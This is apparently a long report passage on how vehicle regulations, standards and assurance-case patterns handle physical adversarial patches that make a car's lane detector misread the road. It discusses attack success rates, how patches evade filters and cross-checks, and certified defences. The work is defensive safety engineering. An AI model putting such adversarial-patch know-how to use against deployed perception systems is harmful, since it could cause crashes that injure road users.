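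Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The parties to the agreement have six months from the notice of 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object, so it can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

Both instruments apply from Level 3 upwards, while lane centring and other driver assistance come under separate rules. A manufacturer must submit a safety case showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring of vehicles in service than on tests with fixed pass marks.

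If the authority compares the system with a human driver in each scenario, the manufacturer has to show that the perception software resists printed patterns or that another part of the system corrects the errors they cause. If the authority compares only overall accident risk, the manufacturer may not have to show either. Regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, which should include an attack published in 2020.

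A manufacturer could still try to make its cybersecurity team responsible for the patch. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a vehicle security company, describes the GTR's cybersecurity provisions as consistent with Regulation 155. The safety case might therefore rely on the Regulation 155 assessment for all deliberate attacks, although that assessment may have left out the patch.

The same boundary affects incident reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal for the official guidance that would change one type of reportable incident from a compromised safety-relevant control unit to any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit. The original wording would not cover the patch, which does not compromise a control unit. The new wording is broader but still describes a threat to a computer. A manufacturer might have to report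 a crash caused by a patch anyway, because the rules require reports of significant safety events.

Governments plan to revise both instruments. A request for a second phase of work, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The amendments could specify which team must deal with deliberate changes to the road scene.

### The AI Act's indirect effect on vehicles

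Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this explicitly includes measures against adversarial examples. The Act describes these as inputs designed to make a model err, which fits the road patch well.

But as adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply this duty directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. Article 2(2) leaves AI safety components in such vehicles to the EU's vehicle legislation. The Act amended that legislation to make the Commission take the high-risk AI requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on these components.

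This could affect the regulation on fully automated vehicles, because the Commission adopted it under a provision that the AI Act later amended. A revision could, for example, require tests with printed patterns. The Commission must take the requirements into account, but it has a lot of discretion in how it does so and could decide that existing safety provisions are sufficient. Article 15 alone does not give an approval authority a reason to reject a car that follows a patch.

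### Voluntary standards

Manufacturers can also use voluntary product standards to build their case. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case and provides long lists of topics for the developer to consider. The developer has to respond to each topic or explain why it does not apply, so a topic on deliberate interference with sensors makes the patch harder to overlook. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. Neither document is aimed at driver assistance such as lane centring.

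PAS 11281 is a British code of practice on security risks that could compromise safety. The edition that BSI (2026) describes covers cyber, physical and cyber-physical risks, and is intended for both manufacturers and infrastructure operators. It could therefore apply to the manufacturer whose car misreads a patch and to the road operator who can remove the patch.

### A list, an assessment or an argument

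A threat list is easy for an authority to check, because the assessor can look for each entry in the manufacturer's documents. It is also the easiest kind of rule to satisfy without considering the road patch. Regulation 155 requires authorities to refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered the threats in Annex 5, so manufacturers have a strong reason to start with those. Lists also take time to change. The proposal on spoofing examples was dated April 2023 and took effect in January 2024, although it faced no opposition.

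A duty to assess every relevant risk does not become outdated as a list of threats does. A manufacturer that leaves the patch attack out of its assessment breaks the rule if the attack is a relevant cyber risk, even if no list includes it. In practice, an assessor will notice the omission only if they know about the attack, and the manufacturer can reply that the attack is a matter for the safety team.

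If a manufacturer must argue that its vehicle is acceptably safe, an assessor can ask what happens when the vehicle meets a printed pattern, without first deciding whether the pattern is a cyber threat. The manufacturer could limit its claim to roads that nobody has tampered with, but it would then have to state and defend that limit. A list of prompts can help people writing a safety case find causes they would otherwise miss, so using both works better than using either alone.

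| Instrument | Form | Binding on manufacturers | Covers lane centring | Can a manufacturer comply without considering malicious patterns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 155, Annex 5 | Threat list | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a narrow reading of the sensor entry |
| Regulation 155, general duty | Assess all relevant risks | Yes | Yes | Only if such patterns are not a relevant cyber risk |
| NHTSA guidance | Examples to consider | No | Yes | Yes, because it is voluntary |
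| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Demonstrate safety | Yes | No | Only if the authority accepts scenarios without them |
| UN Regulation 185 | Argue safety | Not yet in force | No | Only if the authority accepts a safety case without them |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resist adversarial examples | Not directly for type-approved vehicles | Not directly | Yes, unless vehicle rules adopt the requirement |

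Regulation 155 is the only binding instrument in the table that applies directly to lane centring. Whether manufacturers must address the road patch therefore depends largely on how approval authorities interpret the regulation's phrase "any other relevant risk".

### How authorities can enforce the rules

Regulation 155 requires authorities to refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment is not exhaustive or the manufacturer has not protected the vehicle against the risks it identified. Authorities can check a manufacturer's management system at any time and must withdraw its certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. They may also withdraw the approval of a vehicle type. Authorities share their assessment methods and can agree on a common interpretation, so one authority's decision to ask about sensor attacks could influence the others.

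Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an authority has ever used these powers over a physical perception attack, because manufacturers can submit technical details in confidence and authorities upload the approvals to a secure database. A lack of public cases would not show that authorities accept assessments that omit the patch, since an authority could raise the problem and the manufacturer could fix it before approval without either announcing it.

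In a British legal report, Zenzic (2022) considered general product-safety and liability law an unsatisfactory means of enforcement for design failures in complex cybersecurity systems. It noted that authorities had tended to enforce such laws over how people used and maintained vehicles, or when vehicles did not conform to their type approval. A car misled by a patch on the road may conform fully to its approval, so the best opportunity to require a defence is before the authority grants approval.

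## Joint safety and security argument patterns

Several research groups have published argument patterns that cover safety and security together. The road patch fits most easily into patterns that start from something the car must not do, such as leaving its lane, because an attacker is one more possible cause. It fits poorly into arguments built from a list of assets, which can look complete even when the patch is missing. Even with a suitable pattern, engineers can lose track of the attack when the security team reports its results to the safety team.

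### Combining or separating the two arguments

An argument pattern is a template drawn from earlier successful assurance cases. It contains placeholders, such as {system} in "{system} is acceptably safe", that engineers replace with details of their own product. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits Kelly with introducing the idea and analyses 92 studies of such patterns from the past two decades.

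Taguchi, Souma and Nishihara (2015), in *Safe & Sec Case Patterns*, derived joint patterns from the ways of working that they found in research papers and standards. According to Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, these patterns combine safety and security, keep them completely separate, or handle the dependencies between them in various ways, including references in both directions. For lane centring, the options might look like this:

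| Arrangement | Invented argument for lane centring | Place for the road patch |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | One case argues over every cause of wrong steering, accidental or deliberate | Beside worn paint and forged messages |
| Separate | One case argues safety and another argues security, without links | In whichever case a team puts it, or in neither |
| Cross-referenced | Two cases, in which a goal can depend on a goal in the other | At a link between the cases, if someone draws it |

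When a safety team and a security team define cybersecurity threats differently, separate safety and security cases can reproduce that gap. Each case may be sound within its own scope, but no diagram shows the two scopes side by side. A combined case avoids this problem, although whoever writes it still has to think of the adversarial patch.

### Linking a safety goal to a security goal

Warg and Skoglund adapted the two-way reference pattern for automated vehicles. The adapted pattern's top goal is that the system fulfils all the quality attributes defined for it, such as safety, cybersecurity and availability. Each attribute has its own module, and an interplay module covers attributes that affect one another.

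Within an attribute's module, engineers typically argue four things:

- They have analysed the risks and set requirements to reduce them.
- They manage the work adequately.
- They have arrangements for operating and maintaining the vehicle.
- Reviewers have confirmed the results.

For each requirement, developers argue that they have refined, implemented and verified it correctly. They repeat this argument at each level of the design, from the vehicle function down to hardware and software.

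In the interplay module, engineers argue that they have found the dependencies between attributes and included them among the requirements. An away goal, which repeats a claim from another module, marks each dependency.

Warg and Skoglund tried the pattern on a positioning unit with a satellite-navigation receiver, intended for a hypothetical highway autopilot. The safety goal was that automated driving may start only on roads certified for it. The linked security goal was to protect against spoofing that would defeat the safety goal. Such spoofing resembles a physical perception attack, since a false satellite signal could make the car mistake one road for another.

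The same link would work for lane centring. If the safety goal is that the system does not steer the car out of its lane, the security goal can be to protect that behaviour against deliberate disruption. The road patch falls under this goal unless someone narrows the wording to forged messages or altered software.

The choice of attributes could still exclude the patch. The case study used ISO 26262 and a draft of ISO/SAE 21434, so it covered functional safety and cybersecurity. The patch fits best in the interplay between cybersecurity and SOTIF, but the case study had no SOTIF module.

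Engineers can add an attribute without changing the pattern, but the number of pairs they must consider grows quickly. With *n* attributes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so adding SOTIF to safety and security raises the number from one to three, and adding availability as well raises it to six. Warg and Skoglund acknowledge that interplay arguments can become unwieldy.

The claim that engineers have found all the dependencies is also hard to support. Minutes of a joint meeting show that two teams looked for dependencies, but not that anyone considered a printed pattern.

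The pattern also helps with purchased components. A supplier may develop a lane detector before knowing which car will use it, and write an assurance case for an assumed use. The carmaker then needs an argument that the supplier's case holds in the actual vehicle, which Warg and Skoglund call a contract. The supplier must write down its assumptions for the contract to expose them. If one of them is that nobody tampers with the road surface, the carmaker has to defend that assumption or ask for a more robust detector.

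### Reviewing a safety case with an attacker in mind

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, start from a safety case and review how an attacker could affect each claim. They note that the hazards stay the same, but engineers may have to revise their judgement of how likely a hazard is to cause an accident, because an attacker may want to cause one. British official guidance has taken up the idea. *Security-informed safety* (2023), from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider security.

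The example outlines a case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The top claim is that the deployed device delivers its service acceptably, which includes being safe. This claim has two parts, one about the present and one about the future. The present claim depends on the device's configuration, the users' training and the purchased device itself. Confidence in the purchased device comes from evaluating a sample and showing that the supply chain delivers devices equivalent to it.

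The table applies some of their suggested changes to lane centring. The last column is an illustration and does not come from their paper.

| Claim in the safety case | Effect of considering security | Possible consequence for the road patch |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed device delivers its service | Add explicit threat models to the description of its environment | Include someone who alters the road |
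| It will continue to do so | Cover changes in attackers' capability and technology | Reassess when someone publishes a tool that designs patches |
| Users have adequate training | Add security awareness | Warn drivers about suspicious road repairs |
| The supplied device is equivalent to the evaluated one | Keep the wording, but treat the claim as especially significant | Repeat patch tests after retraining the lane detector |
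| The device satisfies its safety properties | Include security properties | Limit how far a printed pattern may shift the detected lane |
| Engineers have addressed vulnerabilities and hazards | Search more deeply and widely | Examine the detector's response to printed patterns |

The consequences are not equally useful; a warning to drivers, for example, would achieve little against a patch that takes effect in under a second. The claim about equivalence matters because, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, it is tricky to support after "small" changes to a digital system. A supplier might call retraining a network a small change, but it could alter which patterns mislead the network.

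If the threat model in the first row describes only people who break in through a network, engineers could review every claim without considering the patch. But the claims concern the service the device delivers, so a reviewer who knows about the patch can raise it without first proving that it compromises an asset.

Bloomfield and colleagues also define safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. A malicious road patch is part of the environment, so security covers it even though the attacker never breaks into a computer.

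They distinguish resilience to the threats a system is designed for from resilience to other threats, including known ones that engineers dismissed as incredible or ignored. They suggest considering an explicit resilience claim to emphasize recovery and adaptation. For lane centring, the claim could be that the car limits the harm when it misdetects the lane for a reason nobody foresaw. It would cover unknown patterns as well as published ones, but it would need evidence about the whole vehicle because the lane detector would already have failed.

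### Adding security to a nearly finished design

*Systematic Pattern Approach for Safety and Security Co-engineering in the Automotive Domain* (Amorim, Martin and colleagues, 2017) covers architectural patterns, which are reusable designs rather than argument templates. Its workflow still matters for an assurance case because it determines which attacks and defences the case can describe.

Safety engineers first analyse the hazards and choose a design that deals with them. Security engineers then look for vulnerabilities in the almost finished architecture and add security measures. Finally, the two groups take turns checking each other's changes until neither needs to make more.

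In the example, a battery could explode if its management system estimates the charge incorrectly. For safety, the engineers add a monitoring channel that checks the main one and can trigger a safe state. For security, they map the data flows and look for any that cross a trust boundary around the in-car system. They add a security gateway because an attacker could send malicious data through the charging interface onto the CAN bus.

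In the checking stage, the researchers find that the gateway could affect safety by delaying the command to stop charging by a few hundred milliseconds, which they consider harmless, or by blocking it altogether. They also find that the charging interface's existing safety functions would not be enough during an attack, and add a separate fail-safe device connected to the monitoring channel.

If the same workflow were applied to lane centring, safety engineers would start with the hazard of leaving the lane. Security engineers would find the patch only if they treated the camera's view as a flow of data from an untrusted source. Amorim and colleagues assume that attacks come from outside the in-car system, as the patch does, but they look for attacks mainly in exchanges between software components. An engineer could draw the road as an external source, though nothing in the charging example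 suggests doing so.

A security gateway would pass on the false lane because the car's own detector produces it. A monitoring channel could help if it detected the lane independently, which the Camry's lane-departure warning did not do in Sato and colleagues' tests.

### Building the argument from assets

Mohamad and colleagues designed CASCADE, a method for building security assurance cases, to meet the requirements of ISO/SAE 21434. It does not combine safety and security arguments, but a cross-referenced safety case could rely on its results. CASCADE is asset-driven, meaning that engineers break down the main security claim by the assets they have identified, so the choices made in a threat analysis carry over into the argument.

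An invented and much simplified case of this kind for lane centring might contain:

| Element | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Lane centring is acceptably secure | The claims about each asset |
| Asset claim | The lane data keeps its integrity | The claims about messages and firmware |
| Threat claim | An attacker cannot forge lane messages | Penetration test of the vehicle network |
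| Threat claim | An attacker cannot replace the detector's firmware | Test of the signature check |
| Assumption | The team has identified all relevant threats | None required |

Every claim in the argument has support, and the evidence may be excellent. The argument omits the road patch because the team understood integrity only as protection from unauthorized changes. If the team had also left the lane data off the asset list, the argument would not even include a claim about the data's integrity.

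Software would probably not detect the omission. Warg and Skoglund suggest automated checks for undeveloped goals, unfilled placeholders and evidence boxes that refer to no evidence. The invented case would pass all of these checks, because they find gaps in what someone has already written, such as an unsupported goal, and a threat that nobody thought of leaves no such gap.

Mohamad describes an earlier approach by Luburic and colleagues that shares this problem with CASCADE. They start from an inventory of assets and diagrams of the data flowing between components, then argue that the components that store, process and transmit each asset protect it. Luburic and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail in the asset list and data-flow diagrams limits what the argument can cover.

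### Can quality claims find the missing attack?

CASCADE addresses this objection through quality assurance, which Mohamad built into the method after finding that published approaches to security cases lacked it. Besides claims about the vehicle, a case can contain claims about its own quality, such as whether a list in the argument is complete. An engineer can use such a claim to question the asset list.

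Stating completeness as a quality claim is better than leaving it as an assumption, for which engineers need not offer evidence. The claim needs support, and an assessor who doubts that support can reject it. Someone who knows about the road patch can also object to that specific claim.

Its practical value depends on where the evidence comes from. Suppose a team claims that its asset list for lane centring is complete:

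- **Comparison with an asset library.** This finds assets that someone forgot to copy. If the library contains only communications, firmware and keys, the comparison confirms the omission.
- **Review by security experts.** This works if a reviewer knows about attacks on perception. A group of network specialists could approve the list in good faith.
- **Comparison with the safety team's hazards.** This would reveal that nothing on the list relates to leaving the lane. But if the lane data is already on the list, the hazard has a matching asset and the check passes.
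- **A search for every outside influence that could cause each hazard.** This can find the patch even if the lane data is on the list, because the patch is an outside influence on the detected lane.

Only the last check directly addresses the problem, and it relies on a hazard analysis. A quality claim can therefore correct an asset-driven case, but only with information from outside the asset list. CASCADE is compatible with such a check, so its asset-driven structure does not make the omission inevitable.

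An evaluation of CASCADE by security experts at a large carmaker indicated that it suited industrial development, matched the company's way of working and could scale to complex products. These findings are useful for judging adoption, but they do not measure how often a quality claim exposes a missing asset or attack.

A further safeguard is to write down the best objection to each quality claim. *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, by Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, includes such rebuttals among the elements of an assurance argument. For the invented case, one rebuttal would be that an attacker can make the lane data wrong without touching the data. The paper also lists external manipulation of sensor inputs, such as jamming and spoofing, among the possible attacks on automated vehicles. It reports concerns that safety cases can encourage box-ticking and confirmation bias,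 and a standard sentence declaring every asset list complete would be an example of both.

### Starting from hazards or from assets

The starting point of an argument affects which causes engineers include. In a hazard-anchored argument, they include any cause that can lead to the hazard, while in an asset-anchored argument, they include only causes that can compromise a listed property of a listed asset. The road patch can make a car leave its lane, so it always belongs in the hazard-anchored argument. It belongs in the asset-anchored argument only if the list contains something like the lane-centring function or the correctness of the perceived lane.

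Arguments anchored in hazards or safety claims can therefore cover the patch attack without changes, while asset-anchored arguments can cover it only after someone adds perception to the list of assets. The current cybersecurity standard allows carmakers to add it, so the two approaches differ in what they cover by default. Unlike a team that starts from hazards, a team that starts from assets has to recognize that perception needs protection before it looks for the attack.

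A joint argument built around hazards can still miss the attack, as an example from an autonomous quarry shows. *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process* (Šurković, Hanić and colleagues) presents a joint argument for driverless vehicles that carry loads around the site. The top goal is that the quarry is acceptably safe to operate. Below it, the argument addresses each identified hazard, including a collision, and then the failures that could lead to that hazard.

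Those failures include not detecting an object in time. The vehicles use lidar and radar to navigate, and a laser aimed at a lidar can cause this failure. But every failure in the published part of the argument is traced to the same attack, which floods the vehicle's internal network with messages. The defences against it are hardware isolation, message authentication, filtering and blocking large numbers of packets, none of which would stop a laser.

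The omission comes from the analysis behind the diagram. Šurković and colleagues begin with hazards, but they model attacks by looking for vulnerabilities in each of the system's assets. Their survey of attack models included one for sensors in control systems, but for the quarry they chose a model of attacks on a vehicle's internal network. A laser attack would fit under the goal about detecting objects, but the chosen model gave them no reason to add one.

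| Pattern or method | Starting point | What it needs to include the road patch |
|---|---|---|
| Warg and Skoglund | Quality attributes, with safety goals linked to security goals | An interplay between SOTIF and cybersecurity |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Claims about the device's service | A threat model that includes someone who alters the road |
| Amorim and colleagues | Hazards, then data flows | The camera's view as an untrusted data flow |
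| Šurković and colleagues | Hazards, then assets | An attack model that covers sensors and the road scene |
| CASCADE | Assets | A wider asset list and a threat that leaves the data unmodified |

The condition for CASCADE has two parts because a team may list the right property and still defend it only against forged messages.

### When security reports no relevant threat

Whichever pattern they choose, many carmakers will probably keep safety and security in separate teams. Johnson and Kelly (2019) argue in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that this is more realistic than using a single method for both. They observe that no unified method has been widely adopted, and attribute this to the complexity of real projects. The two disciplines differ in their processes, language and philosophies.

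Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) keeps safety and security separate but connects them through planned synchronization activities, with the aim of exchanging "the correct information at the right time". *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, uses SSAF to build a joint assurance case and notes that there is little other guidance on structuring one.

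Whether an SSAF argument can include the road patch depends on what the safety and security teams exchange. If the safety team sends the hazard of leaving the lane and the security team considers every way an attacker could cause it, the analysis can include the patch even if the security team has not listed the road as an asset.

The exchange can also fail without either team making a false statement:

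1. The safety team asks whether an attacker could make lane centring steer the car out of its lane.
2. The security team searches its attack paths, which begin at the cellular, Bluetooth and diagnostic connections.
3. It finds that existing controls deal with all of them and replies, "No relevant threat found."
4. The safety team records that security has cleared the hazard.

The security team has established that none of the attacks it examined remains a concern. The safety argument needs a stronger claim, that no credible attack can cause an unacceptable risk of leaving the lane. The security team did not examine the road patch, so only the stronger claim covers it. The word "relevant" makes the two claims easy to confuse, because a security engineer may take it to mean "within the scope of our analysis" while a safety engineer takes it to mean "able to cause this hazard".

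This is an inference from how separate analyses exchange results, and does not describe a known accident. A negative reply is especially easy to misread because "no relevant threat found" gives the safety team nothing to examine. If the security team had found a threat, it would have passed on an attack path, a feasibility rating and perhaps a proposed control, all of which the safety team could question.

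Cross-references do not remove the risk. If the security team replies with one line in a spreadsheet, the safety team may turn that line into an away goal without seeing the list of entry points that limited the search.

Both teams can also leave out the patch because each assumes the other has covered it. The safety team might write in its case that the security case covers deliberate attacks, while the security team writes that SOTIF covers perception errors. GSN's rule against loops would not catch this, because the two assumptions are text in separate documents.

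In slides published by CIF Seminars (2021), Johnson mentions a shortage of qualified security staff and a conflict between openness and keeping security details secret. Both make short replies more likely, because a security team that is short of time or reluctant to circulate details of attacks has reasons to send only its conclusion. Johnson also writes that safety engineering does not yet consider the attacker's intent well, and lists the completeness of the method as an open issue. SSAF therefore gives teams an opportunity to discover the patch but does not guarantee that they will.

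A better reply would name the hazard, the attackers and entry points considered, anything excluded, and the date. For lane centring, it might read: "We found no untreated attack through the cellular, Bluetooth or diagnostic connections. We did not examine changes to the road or to the light reaching the camera." The safety team could then add a goal about altered road scenes and mark it as undeveloped with GSN's symbol, a hollow diamond beneath the goal. The diagram would look unfinished until one of the teams took responsibility for the goal.

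Šurković and colleagues expect engineers to revisit joint safety and security cases more often than cases that cover only safety, because attackers learn and new attacks can invalidate the assumptions behind a joint case.

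## A worked argument and the evidence it needs

A carmaker can argue that lane centring is acceptably safe against road patches by assuming that someone lays one and then limiting the consequences. Nobody has data on how often such attacks happen, so the argument cannot credibly start from their frequency. The argument below is original but built from published parts, and nobody has tried it on a real vehicle. Published experiments support some of it, but most used traffic signs or simulated driving rather than a printed patch on a full-size road.

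### Four goals and their owners

The top goal is that lane centring stays acceptably safe when someone deliberately alters the markings or surface of the road. The goal includes the surface because the road patch leaves the painted lines unchanged. The argument starts from a hazard, so it does not depend on an asset list.

The goal needs limits, because no car can cope with everything a person might do to a road. The carmaker could limit it to an attacker who has studied the same model of car, can lay a printed sheet up to 36 metres long and has no access to the victim's vehicle. These limits would appear as context in GSN, so a reader could see that the case does not cover someone who repaints a whole junction.

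| Supporting goal | Owner | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance: no patch within the limits displaces the detected lane far enough, for long enough, to be dangerous | Safety | The test patches are as strong as a capable attacker's | One patch within the limits that does so |
| Detection: another sensor, a map or a plausibility check exposes the false lane in time | Security | The patch does not also mislead the second source | A false lane that passes the check |
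| Harm limitation: the car or its driver prevents a collision after lane detection fails | Safety | Warnings to the driver do not depend on the false lane | Test drivers who regularly take over too late |
| Response: the carmaker finds and handles new attacks in service | Security | The car records enough to tell an attack from an ordinary error | A confirmed attack that the monitoring missed |

The safety team owns the resistance goal because it already tests the lane detector on tar seams and worn paint, although it needs the security team to supply realistic patches. The security team owns the detection goal because a check has to work against an attacker who knows how it works. Each owner is responsible for completing its goal, and if it decides that the patch is out of scope, the goal stays visibly unfinished.

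Both teams should agree on which observations would defeat the argument before testing. Otherwise, engineers who find an adversarial patch that works may be tempted to dismiss it as unrealistic.

### The risk as a product

For one car on one trip, the probability that a patch causes harm is

P(attempt) × P(fooled | attempt) × P(uncorrected | fooled) × P(harm | uncorrected)

The vertical bar means "given". An attempt means someone has laid a patch in the car's path, and each later probability is conditional on all the earlier events. Resistance lowers the chance that perception is fooled, detection lowers the chance that the error goes uncorrected, and harm limitation lowers the chance that an uncorrected error leads to a collision. The response goal covers changes over time, because a new attack can raise any of these probabilities and a software update can lower them again.

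None of the four goals provides an estimate of P(attempt). It can't be inferred from test mileage, and crash records may not help much, because the attacker may have removed the sheet before an investigator arrives, and an investigator who finds no fault in the car may blame the driver. P(attempt) also depends on the defences, since attackers who learn that one model resists patches can target another, so past counts are a poor guide to future attacks.

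The product of the other three factors is P(harm | attempt), which engineers can study by laying patches on a test track. The result still holds if attacks become more common, provided the attackers use similar methods. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Probability | Check rated on accidental errors | Check rated against an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception is fooled, given an attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 |
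| The error goes uncorrected, given that perception is fooled | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Harm follows, given an uncorrected error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harm, given an attempt | 0.015 | 0.24 |

Both columns describe the same car. In the left-hand column, the engineers have measured how often the cross-check misses an ordinary lane error and assumed it would miss a patch equally often. An attacker who knows about the check will look for a pattern that passes it, and the risk is then 16 times higher.

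A carmaker can use the conditional result without guessing the attack rate. Suppose it will accept no more than one such crash in ten years across its whole fleet. With a conditional probability of 0.24, the fleet can meet only

0.1 / 0.24 ≈ 0.4 patches a year

or about one every two and a half years. With 0.015, it can meet nearly seven a year. Managers and approval authorities can then discuss whether such a limit is believable, which is easier than agreeing on a probability per kilometre. A single patch on a busy road could meet more than seven cars of the same model in a day, so even the lower figure may not be good enough.

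One objection is that a conditional argument could lead carmakers to spend heavily on defending against an attack that hardly anyone attempts. That objection is fair, and the argument does not settle how much a carmaker should spend. It only keeps the expected number of attacks as a separate figure, instead of multiplying it into a total that looks reassuring.

### From wrong frames to a crash

Developers often rate perception software by the share of images it gets right, which does not reveal how often a car will crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, provide a safety case template that connects the two. Engineers first identify a driving scenario and the sequence of perception errors that would be dangerous in it. They then bound the crash probability for that combination as a product:

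P(crash | scenario and error sequence) × P(error sequence | scenario) × P(scenario)

In the case study, a car using a lidar-based detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Physical analysis and simulation showed that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second, would cause a collision. The tracking software drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so for a collision the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during an approach of at most 55 frames.

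The detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of test frames. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 is

Σ C(55, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(55 − *k*), for *k* from 14 to 55

To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used 6.7% for *p* in ordinary scenes and 11% in crowded ones. The formula gives about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. They assumed a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart, and arrived at a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

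That number is a probability per frame, so it is less reassuring than it looks. It corresponds to one crash in about 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres of driving. It is a cautious upper limit, not a prediction. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from crowded scenes, for which the researchers had only 67 test frames, so more data might lower it considerably.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem for the road patch. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, 14 misses are as likely as one, and the probability in ordinary scenes rises from about 0.001% to 6.7%.

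A road patch creates this dependence on purpose. It needs about 0.9 seconds to move a car out of its lane, or 18 frames at 20 frames a second. If a lane detector made independent errors in 5% of frames, the chance of 18 in a row would be

0.05¹⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁴

Yet Sato and colleagues' patches succeeded in nearly every scenario. A requirement for average accuracy would therefore be almost useless. The resistance goal should limit how far a patch can shift the detected lane in one direction, and for how many consecutive frames.

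In the template, engineers split the error rate by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and weight each rate by how often the condition occurs. A patch on the road could be another such condition. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the weights on weather records for rain and sales statistics for vehicle colours, but no comparable record exists for patches. The carmaker can still report the error rate under a patch as a separate, unweighted claim, which is another form of the conditional argument.

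### Deriving attack tests from a safety goal

The resistance and detection goals both need attack tests, and someone has to decide which ones. Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues (2021), in *SaSeVAL*, propose a four-step method:

1. Engineers build a library of threats and match each one to types of attack, using the STRIDE categories.
2. They take the safety goals from the HARA.
3. For each combination of safety goal and attack type, they describe possible attacks and the defences they expect to work.
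4. Once the design is complete, they turn the descriptions into tests.

Wolschke and colleagues then check the library for threats that no description covers, and for each one either add an attack or record why the threat does not apply. The method yielded 23 attack descriptions for an automated car approaching roadworks and 27 safety-critical ones for a system that unlocks a car by smartphone. They did not carry out the attacks, so these figures are evidence that the method generates tests, but not that the tests find weaknesses.

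An attack description for lane centring might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry for the road patch |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | Lane centring does not steer the car out of its lane |
| Interface | The front camera's view of the road |
| Attack type | Spoofing |
| Precondition | The car is travelling at 45 mph beside an oncoming lane, with lane centring on |
| Expected measures | The lane detector resists the patch, or a comparison with a stored map exposes the false lane |
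| The attack succeeds if | The car crosses the lane boundary before a driver could react |
| The attack fails if | The car stays in its lane and, if it detected the patch, records the event |
| Notes for the tester | Design some patches against the detector alone and others against the detector and the map check together |

In the interface field, testers have to name the interface of the asset under attack. Both published examples concern wireless communication, so a team that followed them could again leave out the camera. Wolschke and colleagues say that their approach assures complete security testing, but the tests can be complete only for the hazards and threats that someone has listed.

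Still, the method can handle attacks that, like the road patch, involve no forged data. In the roadworks example, an attacker could replay genuine warnings from another place, and encryption and authentication might not stop this.

Under this method, testers also anticipate defences and design attacks to bypass them. It therefore suits the detection goal, where testing with patches made for an unprotected car would give a misleading result. Even if 300 patches from one design method all fail, the 3/*N* bound suggests only that at most about 1% of similar patches would work. The bound does not cover patches from a better design method.

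### Filters and certified defences

The simplest way to resist a patch is to alter the camera image before the lane detector processes it. The road patch's designers tried five such filters on OpenPilot, including compression, added noise and blurring. At settings that didn't affect normal driving, the patch still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but also made the car leave its lane when there was no patch.

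A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee against every patch up to a given size, whatever its pattern. One such defence, PatchCleanser, covers parts of an image with masks and classifies it again. The masks overlap so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. The developers check that the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. If it does, no single patch of that size can change the final answer, because any wrong label the patch causes disappears when a second mask hides the patch.

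Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested this defence on 2,000 images of German traffic signs, with a patch that could cover 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained network, the guarantee held for only 4.8% of the images, since a mask over the centre of a sign can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. Training the network on masked images raised this to 60.0%, but lowered the defended network's accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 93.7%.

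They also tested the defended network against actual adversarial patches, and it read 85.7% of the signs correctly. But they had designed those patches against the undefended network. An assurance case should therefore use the 60.0%, which holds for any attacker who stays within the size limit. The guarantee did not cover the other 40% of images, although an attacker would not necessarily succeed on all of them.

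It would be difficult to use the same defence for lane centring:

- As a car approaches a long patch in its lane, the patch can fill far more than 2.4% of the camera image, and a mask large enough to hide it might hide the lane lines too.
- A lane detector outputs a shape instead of a label, so engineers would have to decide how closely two shapes must match to count as agreement.
- The study used 36 masks, which give 666 single masks and pairs. Evaluating all of them at 20 frames a second would mean running the network 13,320 times a second.

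The sign tests used only digital patches, so the study also leaves out the effects of printing, lighting and the camera. It shows that a guarantee is possible for a narrow perception task, and that adapting the training to the defence can matter as much as the defence itself.

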